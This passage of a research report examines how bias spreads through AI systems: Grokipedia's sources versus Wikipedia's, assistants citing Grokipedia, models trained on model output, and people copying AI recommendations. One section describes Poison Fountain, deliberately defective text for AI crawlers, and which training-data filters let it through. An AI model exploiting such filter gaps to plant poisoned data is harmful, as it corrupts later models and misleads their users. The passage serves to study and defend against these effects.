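The researchers also used Wikipedia's list of sources that its editors discourage or blacklist. At least one blacklisted source appeared in 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles and 0.6% of Wikipedia's, a ninefold difference. Much of this difference comes from the number of citations. Blacklisted sources made up about 3.75 times as large a share of citations in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia, and doubling the number of citations would by itself raise the difference in the share of articles affected to about 7.5 times.

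DiResta reports in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that 21.7% of Grokipedia's articles on controversial topics cited a source blacklisted by Wikipedia, compared with 2.0% of Wikipedia's own articles. Musk could fairly object that this test judges Grokipedia by the rules of an encyclopedia he considers biased. The reliability ratings are better evidence because they come from outside Wikipedia, and Grokipedia's sources score lower on those too.

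In *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026) compared the kinds of institutions that Grokipedia and Wikipedia cite, without assessing reliability. In September 2026 they collected 1,000 pairs of articles on the topics that Wikipedia's editors had revised most often, and used a language model to sort nearly 600,000 citations into eight types. Because heavily revised articles might not be typical, they repeated the comparison on 200 pairs from Wikipedia's list of core topics. The table shows four of the types as percentages of all citations.

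| Type of source | Most revised: Wikipedia | Most revised: Grokipedia | Core topics: Wikipedia | Core topics: Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 26.7% | 9.9% | 61.8% | 35.8% |
| News | 43.5% | 30.9% | 11.4% | 8.9% |
| Charities and think tanks | 4.3% | 11.8% | 4.0% | 11.7% |
| Posts by private individuals | 1.4% | 6.6% | 0.8% | 3.9% |

All eight types shifted in the same direction in both samples. A second model agreed with the first on 81.8% of a test sample, and human coders often disagreed about the cases where the models differed. Small gaps between similar categories are therefore not reliable, but such errors are unlikely to explain a 26-point gap in academic sources.

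The result seems to contradict Triedman and Mantzarlis, who found 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites and only two among Wikipedia's. But counting websites misses the scholarly books that Wikipedia's editors often cite through Google Books or the Internet Archive, or with no link at all. Mehdizadeh and colleagues instead classified each citation by the work it named.

### Articles about religion and ethnic groups

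Grokipedia cited several sites that Triedman and Mantzarlis group together as anti-immigration, antisemitic or anti-Muslim. It cited The Unz Review 227 times, VDARE 107, FrontPage Magazine 91 and Jihad Watch 73, while the matching Wikipedia articles cited each at most once. Together, these four sites had nearly three times as many Grokipedia citations as the three sites that Wikipedia never cited, and they are more relevant to how Grokipedia might portray Muslims, Jews and immigrants. Grokipedia also cited the Indian right-wing magazine *Swarajya* 6,369 times.

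Rewriting also seems to have changed the politics of the sources cited on subjects such as religion and history. Mehdizadeh and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Mohammadi and Yasseri, which found that rewritten articles on these subjects cited news outlets further to the right than those Wikipedia cited.

Individual articles are harder to interpret. "Racism in the United States" was in a random sample of controversial articles that differed strongly from Wikipedia's, but a similarity score doesn't show how the account of racism changed. The article "Islam" grew from 20,688 words to 34,458 between November 2025 and September 2026, but length doesn't measure slant. In the study by Mehdizadeh and colleagues, "The Holocaust" was among the eight pairs whose mix of sources differed most, but so were the articles on Marilyn Monroe and the *Warriors* novels. The difference therefore isn't evidence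 that Grokipedia treats Jewish history differently from other subjects.

All these measurements concern sources, length or overall similarity. They give reason to suspect bias in how Grokipedia portrays particular groups, but confirming it would require comparing the traits and actions that matched articles attribute to those groups.

### Inherited, automatic or deliberate?

Some of Grokipedia's bias must come from Wikipedia. If Wikipedia has few biographies of Dalit writers, an encyclopedia that copies its articles will have few as well. Starting with the most popular articles may add to this bias, since readers in five countries (the United States, Britain, India, Canada and Australia) accounted for 95% of views of the Wikipedia articles that had Grokipedia counterparts at launch. But copying can't explain why Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia. Grok's training data could explain some of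 the difference, but xAI has not disclosed what the data contain.

The way the system finds sources is another possible cause. In the most-revised articles, Grokipedia has about 21 citations per 1,000 words whatever the subject, which Mehdizadeh and colleagues consider consistent with a mechanical quota. A system that has to add a citation about every 47 words might use weak sources such as Reddit posts. But a quota alone doesn't explain the choice of sources, because Wikipedia's articles in the same sample have more citations per word and still rely more on academic work. Access may matter more, since a system that searches the open web can easily find a think tank's report but often can't read a scholarly book.

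Careless source selection would also explain citations with no obvious political purpose. At launch, Grokipedia cited the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* 2,903 times, Iran's Press TV 778 times and Ancient Origins, a site accused of pseudoscience, 7,665 times. One article cited its subject's account on X, Musk's social network, 99 times.

Deliberate direction differs from both because someone wants the output to change in a particular way. Musk said openly that he wanted to correct a left-wing bias, and the heavy rewriting of controversial articles fits that aim. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that the article "Media bias in the United States" had replaced Wikipedia's history of the press with a discussion of "left-liberal slant". The article on Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, criticised his record on prosecuting child sexual exploitation during the "grooming gang" scandals,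 an accusation Musk had also made. The researchers warn that they looked at too few articles to generalise.

Grokipedia's overall shift to the right appears modest. Two studies cited by Vlahos and colleagues found that both Grokipedia and Wikipedia mostly frame topics from the left, with Grokipedia consistently somewhat to the right of Wikipedia. The rightward shift is some evidence of steering, since most of the larger models that Khan and colleagues tested favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets by default.

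Still, xAI has not published enough about its instructions or search system for outsiders to separate these causes. Musk's aim and the difference in sources are both documented, but the claim that his aim produced the difference is an inference. xAI could test it by having Grok write the same articles with and without the instructions, first from a fixed set of documents and then with its usual search.

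The distinction affects the remedy. A developer whose audit shows that a model has inherited a stereotype will usually want to remove it, but an owner who asked for a change in slant may see the same kind of audit as proof that the project is working.

### Mistakes and useful finds

Adair, a journalism professor who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, examined Grokipedia's two articles about himself for Nieman Lab, a site that covers journalism. One merged him with a baseball coach of the same name and credited him with 19 years in the minor leagues. The other was about the right man, but its 5,600 words contained 32 errors, only seven of which seemed to be entirely made up.

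Wikipedia's article about Adair is 700 words long and has no errors, but he found that it highlights trivial events, neglects larger ones and includes no criticism of his work. He argues that Grokipedia adds content and context that Wikipedia often lacks, because the model is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet. He also argues that Grokipedia can sometimes make an article more balanced.

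That ability could help people and communities that Wikipedia barely covers. It would also expose them to Grokipedia's worst mistakes, because readers are less likely to notice that a little-known person's biography has been merged with someone else's. Adair could recognise the errors because the articles were about him. He suggests that Wikipedia's editors could learn from Grokipedia as they debate how to use AI, which would keep people in charge of checking what the model finds.

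### How Grokipedia reaches other assistants

In January 2026, the Guardian found ChatGPT citing Grokipedia in the first prominent press test. The model was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced. According to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*, the model cited the site for claims about the Iranian government's ties to a telecoms company and in answers about Richard Evans, a historian who testified in a libel case brought by a Holocaust denier. It did not cite Grokipedia when asked about media bias against Donald Trump. OpenAI replied that the model searches a broad range of sources and applies safety filters against links associated with severe harms. According to Heise's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia*, Grokipedia content had also appeared in Claude's answers.

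The marketing firm Profound estimated in early 2026 that Grokipedia supplied 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations, Storyboard18 reported. The widely repeated larger figures come from Law, who works for Ahrefs, a company that sells data on search traffic. In March 2026, Ahrefs's database of AI answers contained 356,200 citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia. Most of the Grokipedia citations came from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-style version of Google's search engine.

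Wikipedia therefore had 70 times as many AI citations as Grokipedia, but 1,615 times as much estimated traffic from search engines. Relative to that traffic, AI systems cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often. This ratio suggests that traffic figures understate Grokipedia's influence, since people who never visit the site can still receive its claims in an assistant's answer. It doesn't mean that AI systems prefer Grokipedia to Wikipedia when both are available.

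Grokipedia's reach may have fallen since then. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* (2026) described a sharp drop in the site's visibility in February, reportedly in ChatGPT as well as Google. In April, Stan Ventures, a search-marketing company, claimed that ChatGPT had stopped citing the site before its Google rankings collapsed in March. That claim is hard to reconcile with Law's figures unless those figures include citations from earlier months. All these counts predate the restart in September.

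Even a small share of citations could matter for obscure subjects, where an assistant has few other pages to choose from. The Guardian's examples hint at this, since the model cited Grokipedia when answering specialised questions but not when asked about Trump and the media. Taha Yasseri, one of the researchers who compared the encyclopedias, warns in comments published by Trinity College Dublin that citing such sites can reinforce existing biases, because "fluency is easily mistaken for reliability".

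Grokipedia also cites Grok's own output. At launch, it cited conversations between users and the Grok chatbot 1,050 times. In one, a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. A claim from Grok's answer appeared near the start of Grokipedia's article about him, with the conversation as its source. By September 2026, Mehdizadeh and colleagues had found 269 citations of Grokipedia itself in 29 of the 1,000 articles they studied, including those on Iran and Israel.

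A user's hostile question can therefore shape a chatbot's answer, an encyclopedia article can use that answer as a source, and another company's assistant may then cite the article. Researchers and journalists have documented each of these steps, but they have not documented any one claim passing through all of them. This process doesn't require retraining a model, because each system only has to find and reuse what another has published.

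## Models trained on the output of models

Grokipedia's claims can reach other assistants through search alone. They can also reach future models through training, because developers collect text from the web and increasingly add text that models write for them. If an older model exaggerated a stereotype in that text, a newer one learns the exaggerated version and may exaggerate it again.

### When a loop amplifies

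Suppose that 60% of the engineers in a corpus are men. A model learns this share exactly and then writes the whole corpus for the next model, which does the same. At a temperature of 1, each model reproduces the share it learned, so the share stays at 60% on average. At 0.8, the exponent in the temperature formula is 1.25, which raises the share to 62%. The next model raises it to 65%.

| Round | Men's share of output, corpus all machine-written | Men's share of output, corpus half original human text |
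|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% |
| 3 | 69% | 65% |
| 4 | 73% | 65% |
| 5 | 78% | 66% |

Without human text, the share of men keeps climbing towards 100%. When half of each new corpus is the original human text, that half brings the share back towards 60% each time. The share settles near 63% in the mixed corpus and near 66% in the model's output.

Small groups lose proportionally more. If a religious minority made up 10% of the characters in the original corpus, five rounds of training on only machine-written text at the same temperature would reduce its share to 0.1%. If half the training text were human-written, the group's share of the output would settle near 4%. Real models sample words, not groups, so the actual effect of a given temperature could be weaker or stronger.

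Even faithful sampling preserves shares only on average. If a group appears in one text in 1,000 and a model writes 1,000 texts, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the group. The next model would then have no texts about the group to learn from.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, analysed this kind of loop shortly before the release of ChatGPT. They proved a limit on how far the bias can drift:

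maximum drift = model's own error × (new human examples + new machine examples) ÷ new human examples

In a single round, a model's output can differ from its training data by at most the model's own error. The multiplier on that difference over many rounds is 2 if half of the new examples come from people, and 5 if only a fifth do. In the half-human column above, the share in the model's output is eventually 3.1 points higher than the share in its corpus, and doubling that gives the rise from 60% to 66.2%.

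Human data works well against the growth of bias only when the model's own error is small. Taori and Hashimoto retrained a photo-labelling system on the image collection in which Zhao and colleagues had found women over-labelled as cooks. In activities where about 70% of the people in the data were women, the first model labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds of retraining, the share was 97% when the model supplied four fifths of the new labels and 95% when people supplied half of them. In a simpler task, where half of the pictures showed dogs and the model started with a small error, the share of "dog" labels rose by less than one percentage point.

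Repeatedly training a model on its own output can also reduce a bias. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2, a small early language model, complete sentences from a collection in which 23% of the texts were toxic. Only 14.5% of its first completions were toxic. When the model searched for the most likely complete sentence, 13 rounds of retraining lowered the toxic share to 11.5%. When it sampled more faithfully, the share ended where it had started.

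### Model collapse

Repeated training on generated text can also cause model collapse, in which models get worse at predicting human text over successive rounds and their own writing usually becomes less varied. Rare words, facts and styles tend to disappear first, for the same reason that a rare group can vanish from a sample of 1,000 texts. Models also make mistakes that no human text contained, and later models learn them.

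Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested how much a model's method of choosing words affects the results of training on its output. They trained two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on Wikipedia articles, then retrained each on its own continuations of those articles for nine rounds. Human text scored 89 on a measure of varied wording. At a temperature of 0.9, slightly below the 1.0 at which a model picks words according to its predicted probabilities, SmolLM2's score fell from 83 to 24 and GPT-2's from 88 to 25.

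At a temperature of 1, SmolLM2's output stayed varied, and the model got only slightly worse at predicting human text. GPT-2's output also stayed varied, but its resemblance to human writing fell from 90 to 7 on a scale where human text scores 100. Faithful sampling therefore helps only if the model has learned its corpus well, because a weak model's samples reproduce its mistakes.

These models trained only on generated continuations, a harsher setup than any developer would choose. Drayson and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which keeping the original human data and adding each round's output to it greatly reduced the damage. They also built a detector that estimates how likely each text is to be machine-written, and used it to give probable human texts more weight in training. This prevented collapse when the corpus contained enough human writing.

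### Biographies over five rounds

None of this shows whether collapse makes a language model more prejudiced. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested this in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* using Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters and is tiny by current standards. They trained it on 27,752 real biographies, in equal numbers for 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies and trained it on those, repeating this for five rounds.

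For "seeded" text, the model completed a real biography from its first 30 tokens. For "few-shot" text, it read three real biographies and then wrote a new one for a given profession. The researchers ran each version in two ways. In some runs, every round restarted from the same model, so only the text could carry changes from one round to the next. In others, each round continued training the previous round's model, so changes could also build up in its parameters.

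To measure bias, they had the model read real biographies that were not in its training data. It had to choose between each person's true profession and a related one, such as attorney or paralegal. They then calculated a gap for each profession:

gap = share of men's biographies the model gets right − share of women's biographies it gets right

The researchers squared the 28 gaps, averaged the squares and took the square root, so that positive and negative gaps would not cancel out. The result is the equal-opportunity gap, in percentage points, which is zero if the model recognises men and women equally well in every profession.

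In the table, round 0 is the model after its first training on the real biographies. The "human text" column comes from a comparison model that trained on the same biographies five times in total.

| Round | Human text | Seeded, continuing | Few-shot, continuing | Seeded, restarting | Few-shot, restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 |
| 1 | 12.57 | 15.84 | 16.36 | 17.51 | 16.39 |
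| 2 | 11.31 | 15.37 | 18.82 | 17.40 | 16.44 |
| 3 | 12.44 | 15.90 | 15.64 | 14.15 | 18.15 |
| 4 | 12.57 | 20.37 | 13.93 | 18.34 | 19.66 |
| 5 | – | 19.38 | 13.45 | 17.92 | 18.90 |

In every comparison the table allows, generated text produced a larger gap than human text. This is good evidence that the generated text itself increased the bias, rather than extra training alone.

In the seeded run that continued from the last model, the gap for attorneys grew from 20 to 49 points because the model increasingly mistook female attorneys for paralegals. For nurses, the gap in women's favour grew from 9 to 43 points as the model mistook more male nurses for physicians.

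The evidence for steady growth is weaker. In the last three rounds of the same run, the gap for physicians went from 5 points to 44 and then to 12. Physicians, attorneys and interior designers account for more than half of the squared total behind the peak of 20.37. Proskurina and colleagues report no repeat runs or error bars, so chance may explain some of the variation. In the seeded run with restarts, the whole increase came in the first round or soon after, with no clear trend afterward. The few-shot run with restarts looks most like a compounding loop, since its gap rose in each of the first four rounds.

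The researchers conclude that continuing to train the last model gives worse results than restarting. That holds for the seeded text, where the gap peaked at 20.37 with continued training and 18.34 with restarts. For few-shot text, however, the peak was higher with restarts, at 19.66, than with continued training, at 18.82.

The seeded runs also cast some doubt on the idea that human text protects a model. The gap still grew with a 30-token opening, when people had written almost half of the average biography. But the human text always came first, so the model's own associations could shape the rest.

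### Does bias grow before quality falls?

Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias rises before the usual signs of model collapse appear, and they call this early stage "fairness collapse". If they are right, a developer who watched only for the usual signs could miss the rise in bias.

Part of their evidence is that in the seeded run with continued training, perplexity kept improving, from 16.07 to 10.55, while the gap widened. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training text. Text like its own output is easy for a model to predict, so perplexity would fall even if the model were getting worse at predicting human text. Perplexity also fell, to 12.01, in the model trained only on human biographies.

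They also tracked MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions that tests general knowledge. In that seeded run, the score fell from 42% to 32% over the five rounds. It had already dropped to 34% by round four, when the gap peaked, so the two problems largely developed together. Training on nothing but short biographies, whoever wrote them, seems to have made the models forget other things, and this probably explains most of the loss. The model trained only on human biographies fell from 42% to 35% over four further training runs, almost as far as the seeded model had fallen by round four.

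The runs with restarts support the claim better. After one round of seeded text, the gap had risen by more than 4 points, while the MMLU score was still 42%. By round four of the few-shot version, the gap had risen by 6.5 points and the MMLU score had fallen by less than 3 points. The model had even improved at recognising professions, from 80% to 83%.

In the few-shot run with continued training, the gap peaked at 18.82 in round two and then returned to 13.45. However, the model's MMLU score ended at 25%, which is what guessing would give on questions with four options, and its accuracy on professions fell to 72%. A model that guessed every profession at random would have no gap, so a falling gap in a failing model is weak evidence that the model has become fairer.

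Other tests gave mixed results. In the seeded run with continued training, the share of gender stereotypes that the model preferred on CrowS-Pairs rose from 57.8% to 61.3% after one round, then fell to 55.6%. Its score on SoFA, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the same stereotype about different groups, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. Because all of these results concern gender, the experiment gives no direct evidence about ethnicity, religion or caste. The researchers also warn that much larger models may behave differently.

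### Model-written training examples

Developers also use generated text in fine-tuning, a short stage of extra training on examples of a particular task. They often have too few real examples, so they ask a model to write more. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports one case in which generated text made up over half of the data for adapting a model to a specific culture. Li, Chen and colleagues use the term "bias inheritance" to mean that a model's biases are passed on, and may be strengthened, through such examples.

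In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of real text and the model's own output. The machine-written share, which they call the bias ratio, was 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. For the tests on gender, the real text was biographies from six professions, and the model wrote more biographies from seven types of prompt. A neutral prompt asked for a biography of, say, a dentist. Others specified a gender or a name, or described two colleagues and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one".

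After the fine-tuning, the model recommended higher salaries for everyone, but the increase was larger for men. Yet the biographies it had written from the neutral prompt featured more women than men in five of the six professions, including software engineering. How often a group appears in generated text is therefore a poor predictor of what a model will learn from that text.

Li and colleagues also report that the model got better at identifying the professions of men and worse at identifying those of women. Their charts show that this narrowed the gap, although they describe it as widening. The model was more accurate on women's biographies (about 85% to 87%) than on men's (about 80% to 82%).

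The result most relevant to ethnic bias came from a hiring test in which the model chose among eight equally qualified candidates, a man and a woman with names from each of four cultures. As the researchers added machine-written biographies, the model chose people with Arabic names less often and people with Spanish names more often. The disparities were largest when the prompt mentioned neither gender nor culture.

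The researchers then repeated the process over several rounds, each time mixing equal amounts of new human-written and machine-written biographies. The share of Arabic candidates kept falling. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, and the model got worse at identifying professions for both. Keeping half the text human did not stop the drift, though the experiment doesn't show how much worse the drift would have been without the human text.

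When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o-mini, replacing half of 89,600 real biographies with machine-written ones, the results moved in the opposite direction. The model recommended lower salaries for men and higher ones for women, and selected more women. A small DeepSeek model also shifted towards women, while four Qwen models shifted towards men, generally with a wider salary gap in the larger ones. The researchers suggest that alignment tuning had already biased GPT-4o-mini towards women and that its own output reinforced this bias. That would fit the simple calculation above, in which a loop strengthens whatever bias the model adds, but they didn't test an untuned version of the model.

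Results on cultural bias were mixed too. When 10% or 20% of its training text was machine-written, Llama generally became better at detecting hate speech and spam in four languages, but it became worse at recognising prejudice against specific groups, such as misogyny and homophobia. At 20% and 50%, it also used more negative adjectives in stories about characters with Arabic names, while its stories about characters with Spanish names became more positive.

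The researchers tried three remedies:

- They put a warning before each machine-written example, saying that the text might contain bias. This worked best for gender and for simple classification, but it sometimes backfired when the example compared two groups directly.
- They replaced words such as "Arabic" or "she" with a placeholder or a neutral term. This helped most when machine-written text was only 5% of the data. It can't remove a stereotype that lies in the rest of the sentence.
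- They added a penalty during training when the model's internal representations of real and generated text differed too much on average. This helped most when the two kinds of text were far apart, and more with salaries than with hiring.

No remedy worked across all the tasks. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples differs from training on trillions of tokens, where any one source has less influence.

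### How much of the web is machine-written?

The risk of training models on web text depends on how much of that text other models have written. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the most careful estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to August 2026 in Common Crawl, the archive behind many training corpora. They ran AI-detection software on the pages and corrected for its errors, partly by checking how many pages it wrongly flagged from the years before AI-generated text was common.

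By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year in 2023 and 2024. The 24% includes pages that people wrote and AI edited, so the share that AI wrote from scratch must be lower.

The spread is very uneven:

| Type of page | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
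| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Sites with the most important links | 11.6% |
| Sites with the least important links | 27.5% |

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* gives a much lower figure for English pages, 10% in July 2026. Pew used one of the same detectors but reported the raw share of flagged pages. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, which together with unreadable pages make up about 42% of the archive. Their English figure would fall only to about 19%, still almost twice Pew's, even if people had written all of the excluded pages.

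New pages matter more to a feedback loop than old ones. Pew Research Center found signs of AI writing in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10% to 15% of all pages give a date. If new training data had the same mixture, Taori and Hashimoto's multiplier would be about 1.5, compared with 2 if half the data were AI-written. A bias that a model exaggerates by 4 points could then drift by about 6. This estimate is rough because developers also keep older human text and add synthetic data on purpose, and because the web's new AI-written pages come from many companies' models, which have different biases.

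### Filters that miss machine-written text

Developers discard most of what they collect from the web, but their filters select for quality, not human authorship. Some may favour machine-written text. *PLLuM* (2025), which documents a family of Polish models, describes a pipeline that removes text with high perplexity. This would tend to keep predictable machine-written text and discard some unusual human writing.

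The examples used to train a filter can have a similar effect. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the filter for OLMo 2's training data was trained partly on synthetic instructions as examples of good text. A weak page may also pass a filter just because a model has polished its style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia articles. This reversed the FineWeb-Edu filter's decision on about 7% of them, letting in pages it would otherwise have rejected.

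*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested filters on text from Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately defective text for AI crawlers to collect. The steps used to build C4 kept 50.8% of the text, those for FineWeb kept 13.0%, and those for DCLM kept only 0.1%. The filters removed text because it was formatted like technical documentation, not because of its defects, so even DCLM's success was partly luck. The FineWeb-Edu classifier scored the text higher than ordinary web pages. Filters did much better against crawler traps, which are sites that generate endless pages to waste a crawler's time, letting through at most 6.7% of their text.

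A developer could use a detector for machine-written text, as Drayson and colleagues did, but detectors work much better in some languages than in others. One that Visokay and colleagues considered caught only 15% of the machine-written text in languages other than English, so they used it only on English pages. A corpus filtered with this detector would keep most of the generated text in smaller languages, which have less human writing to balance it.

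Giving more weight to university and government sites would bring in more human-written text without requiring a detector for AI-generated text. It would also shift the corpus towards institutions and away from the personal and local sites where many small communities publish their own accounts.

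## People who take over a system's bias

Bias can also pass from a model to the people who use it. A recruiter may copy a biased recommendation without thinking any worse of the candidates it passed over. After many such recommendations, the recruiter may start making similar choices without the model, at least for a while. A prejudice that still affected how the recruiter treated people months later would be more serious. Most experiments measure copying or a short-lived shift in judgement, and very few could detect a lasting prejudice.

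### Copying a hiring recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to shortlist candidates for 16 occupations. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates had equally good CVs. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate lacked the qualifications and was included to disguise the study's purpose and catch inattentive participants.

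The researchers wrote the "AI" recommendations themselves to control the bias. The moderate versions either copied or reversed the preference for white candidates that three real language models had shown when ranking CVs. Since participants had to choose three of the four qualified candidates, every valid shortlist had two people from one group and one from the other. The table shows the estimated share of shortlists with two white candidates.

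| Candidates the AI recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| White and non-white equally | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly white | 75% | 70% |
| Only white | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly non-white | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white | 9% | 14% |

The widely quoted figure of 90% refers to shortlists, not individual candidates. If 90% of shortlists have two white candidates, each white candidate has about a 95% chance of an interview and each equally qualified non-white candidate about 55%, which is still a large disadvantage. Without recommendations, everyone's chance is about 75%.

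Participants followed the AI about as readily when it favoured non-white candidates as when it favoured white ones, so they were copying its recommendations rather than acting on a prejudice of their own. The task made copying easy, because a recommendation is a reasonable way to choose between four equally good CVs and nobody's job depended on the result. A professional recruiter with one clearly better candidate might resist more. The researchers also discarded about a third of the trials, partly because participants had picked the unqualified candidate and because some of the recommendations contained an error.

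In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson says that people accepted the bias unless it was obvious. But in the table, between 85% and 91% of shortlists favoured a group when the AI recommended only that group, which suggests that people usually accepted obvious bias too.

Distrusting the AI didn't reliably protect people from its bias either. Among participants who rated the recommendations as poor, an AI that recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs still lowered the share of majority-white shortlists by about 45 percentage points. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant hardly changed their choices when a severely biased AI followed the familiar stereotype of white candidates in high-status jobs and others in low-status ones, but their choices shifted by 49 points when it reversed that stereotype.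 People may find it easier to recognise a bias they have heard about, although this part of the analysis was exploratory.

Wilson and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which 260 people worked with a system that favoured German or Turkish candidates. Participants relied on it less when they noticed the bias.

### Advice that follows or reverses a stereotype

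*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on gender with 782 people. Participants looked at photographs of 24 strangers and chose the traits that fitted their first impression of each. In the first two experiments, they picked two traits from a list of six, of which people associate two with men, two with women and two with neither. Their unaided choices already leaned towards the stereotypes.

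They then judged 24 new faces with two of the traits highlighted, supposedly by an AI that had analysed the photograph, though the researchers had chosen the traits in advance. When the highlighted traits matched the stereotype, participants' choices became more stereotyped than before. When the traits contradicted it, participants followed the highlights and gave more "male" traits to women than to men, which is the "reversal" in the paper's title.

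Participants did resist in one respect. They followed advice about women equally often whether it matched the stereotype or not, but they followed advice about men less often when it recommended "female" traits. Allan and colleagues measured how much of the system's bias reached people's choices:

share passed on = bias in participants' choices ÷ bias in the recommendations

In the second experiment, this share was 46% for stereotyped advice and 29% for advice that contradicted the stereotype. Even a system that gave both kinds of advice equally often would therefore make its users' choices somewhat more stereotyped, at least in this task.

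In the last two experiments, GPT-3.5 turned the traits into short character descriptions. These descriptions made advice against the stereotype more persuasive than highlighting had, and the difference between the two kinds of advice was no longer statistically significant. Descriptions built from neutral traits removed participants' bias completely when GPT-3.5 had to use the exact trait words, but some bias remained when it could paraphrase them.

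The advice stayed on the screen while participants chose, and they were not asked to judge more faces without it afterwards. The experiments therefore show that people copy stereotypes from advice they can see, but not whether they still apply those stereotypes once the advice is gone. All the faces were of young white adults, so the experiments did not test stereotypes about ethnicity.

### A slight tendency to see sadness

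Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, came closer to measuring a change in people's own judgement. Their experiments, with 1,401 participants in total, included a chain from people to an AI and then to other people.

Fifty people each looked at 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "sad" 53.1% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65.3% of new groups as sad.

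Fifty new participants then did the task. On their own, they answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. For each of the next 300 groups, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. Their initial answers were "sad" 50.7% of the time in the first of six blocks and 61.4% in the last. Copying can't explain this increase, because they gave their initial answer for each group before seeing the network's.

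The network exaggerated the original bias because the human answers were unreliable, matching the true average only 63% of the time. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the network on other sets of answers with the same 3-point lean towards "sad". The network's bias stayed at 3 points when the answers were otherwise correct, but it answered "sad" every time when they were otherwise random. Because the faces didn't help predict the random answers, the network could match the most answers by always giving the more common one. Zhao and colleagues' photo-labelling system could similarly improve its accuracy by favouring common answers, but a language model at a temperature of 1 would not necessarily exaggerate a bias in this way.

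Glickman and Sharot also replaced the network with people. Participants who had studied the first group's answers said "sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more than the first group. When new participants saw these human answers, their own judgements didn't drift. In two further versions, the researchers misled participants about who their partner was. The table shows how far participants' answers moved towards "sad" on average from their own starting point, and how often they changed an answer when the partner disagreed.

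| Real partner | What participants believed | Average shift, in points | Changed answer after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 | 33% |
| AI | Human | 3.9 | 17% |
| Human | AI | 2.5 | 32% |
| Human | Human | 0.9 (not significant) | 11% |

Believing that the partner was an AI made people much more willing to change an answer. That belief had less effect on the drift in their own judgement, which depended more on how biased the partner's answers were. The human answers were much less biased than the network's, so the all-human chain doesn't show that people would resist an equally biased person.

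The experiment, often cited as evidence of a feedback loop, tested only one pass. The researchers did not train a new network on the last group's answers, so nobody knows whether a second pass would have increased the bias further. The participants also had little reason to hold on to their own judgment of 12 faces they had seen for half a second. Glickman and Sharot point out that learning from a system that seems more capable can be rational. People may defend their opinions about an ethnic group more strongly than their judgment of the faces.

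### Pictures of financial managers

In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot tested a social stereotype. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. In the United States, only 44.3% of financial managers are men of any ethnicity.

One hundred people took part, including a control group. In each of 100 trials, they saw photographs of six people (a white man and woman, an Asian man and woman, and a Black man and woman) and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. The main group then saw sets of three AI-generated pictures for 1.5 seconds each, while the control group saw abstract patterns. Afterwards, everyone repeated the original task.

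Among participants who saw the generated pictures, the share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In the control group, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The pictures therefore raised the share by about 7 points relative to the control group, but with so few participants, the true effect could be from 1 to 13 points.

This is the most direct evidence that generated content can shift a judgement involving ethnicity after people stop seeing it. But participants were guessing who was likely to hold a job, and some may have treated the pictures as information about real financial managers or as a hint about the expected answer. A change in those guesses doesn't show that participants became less willing to hire a Black woman. The second test also came immediately after the pictures, and the researchers say they still need to study how long the effect lasts.

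### Writing with a biased assistant

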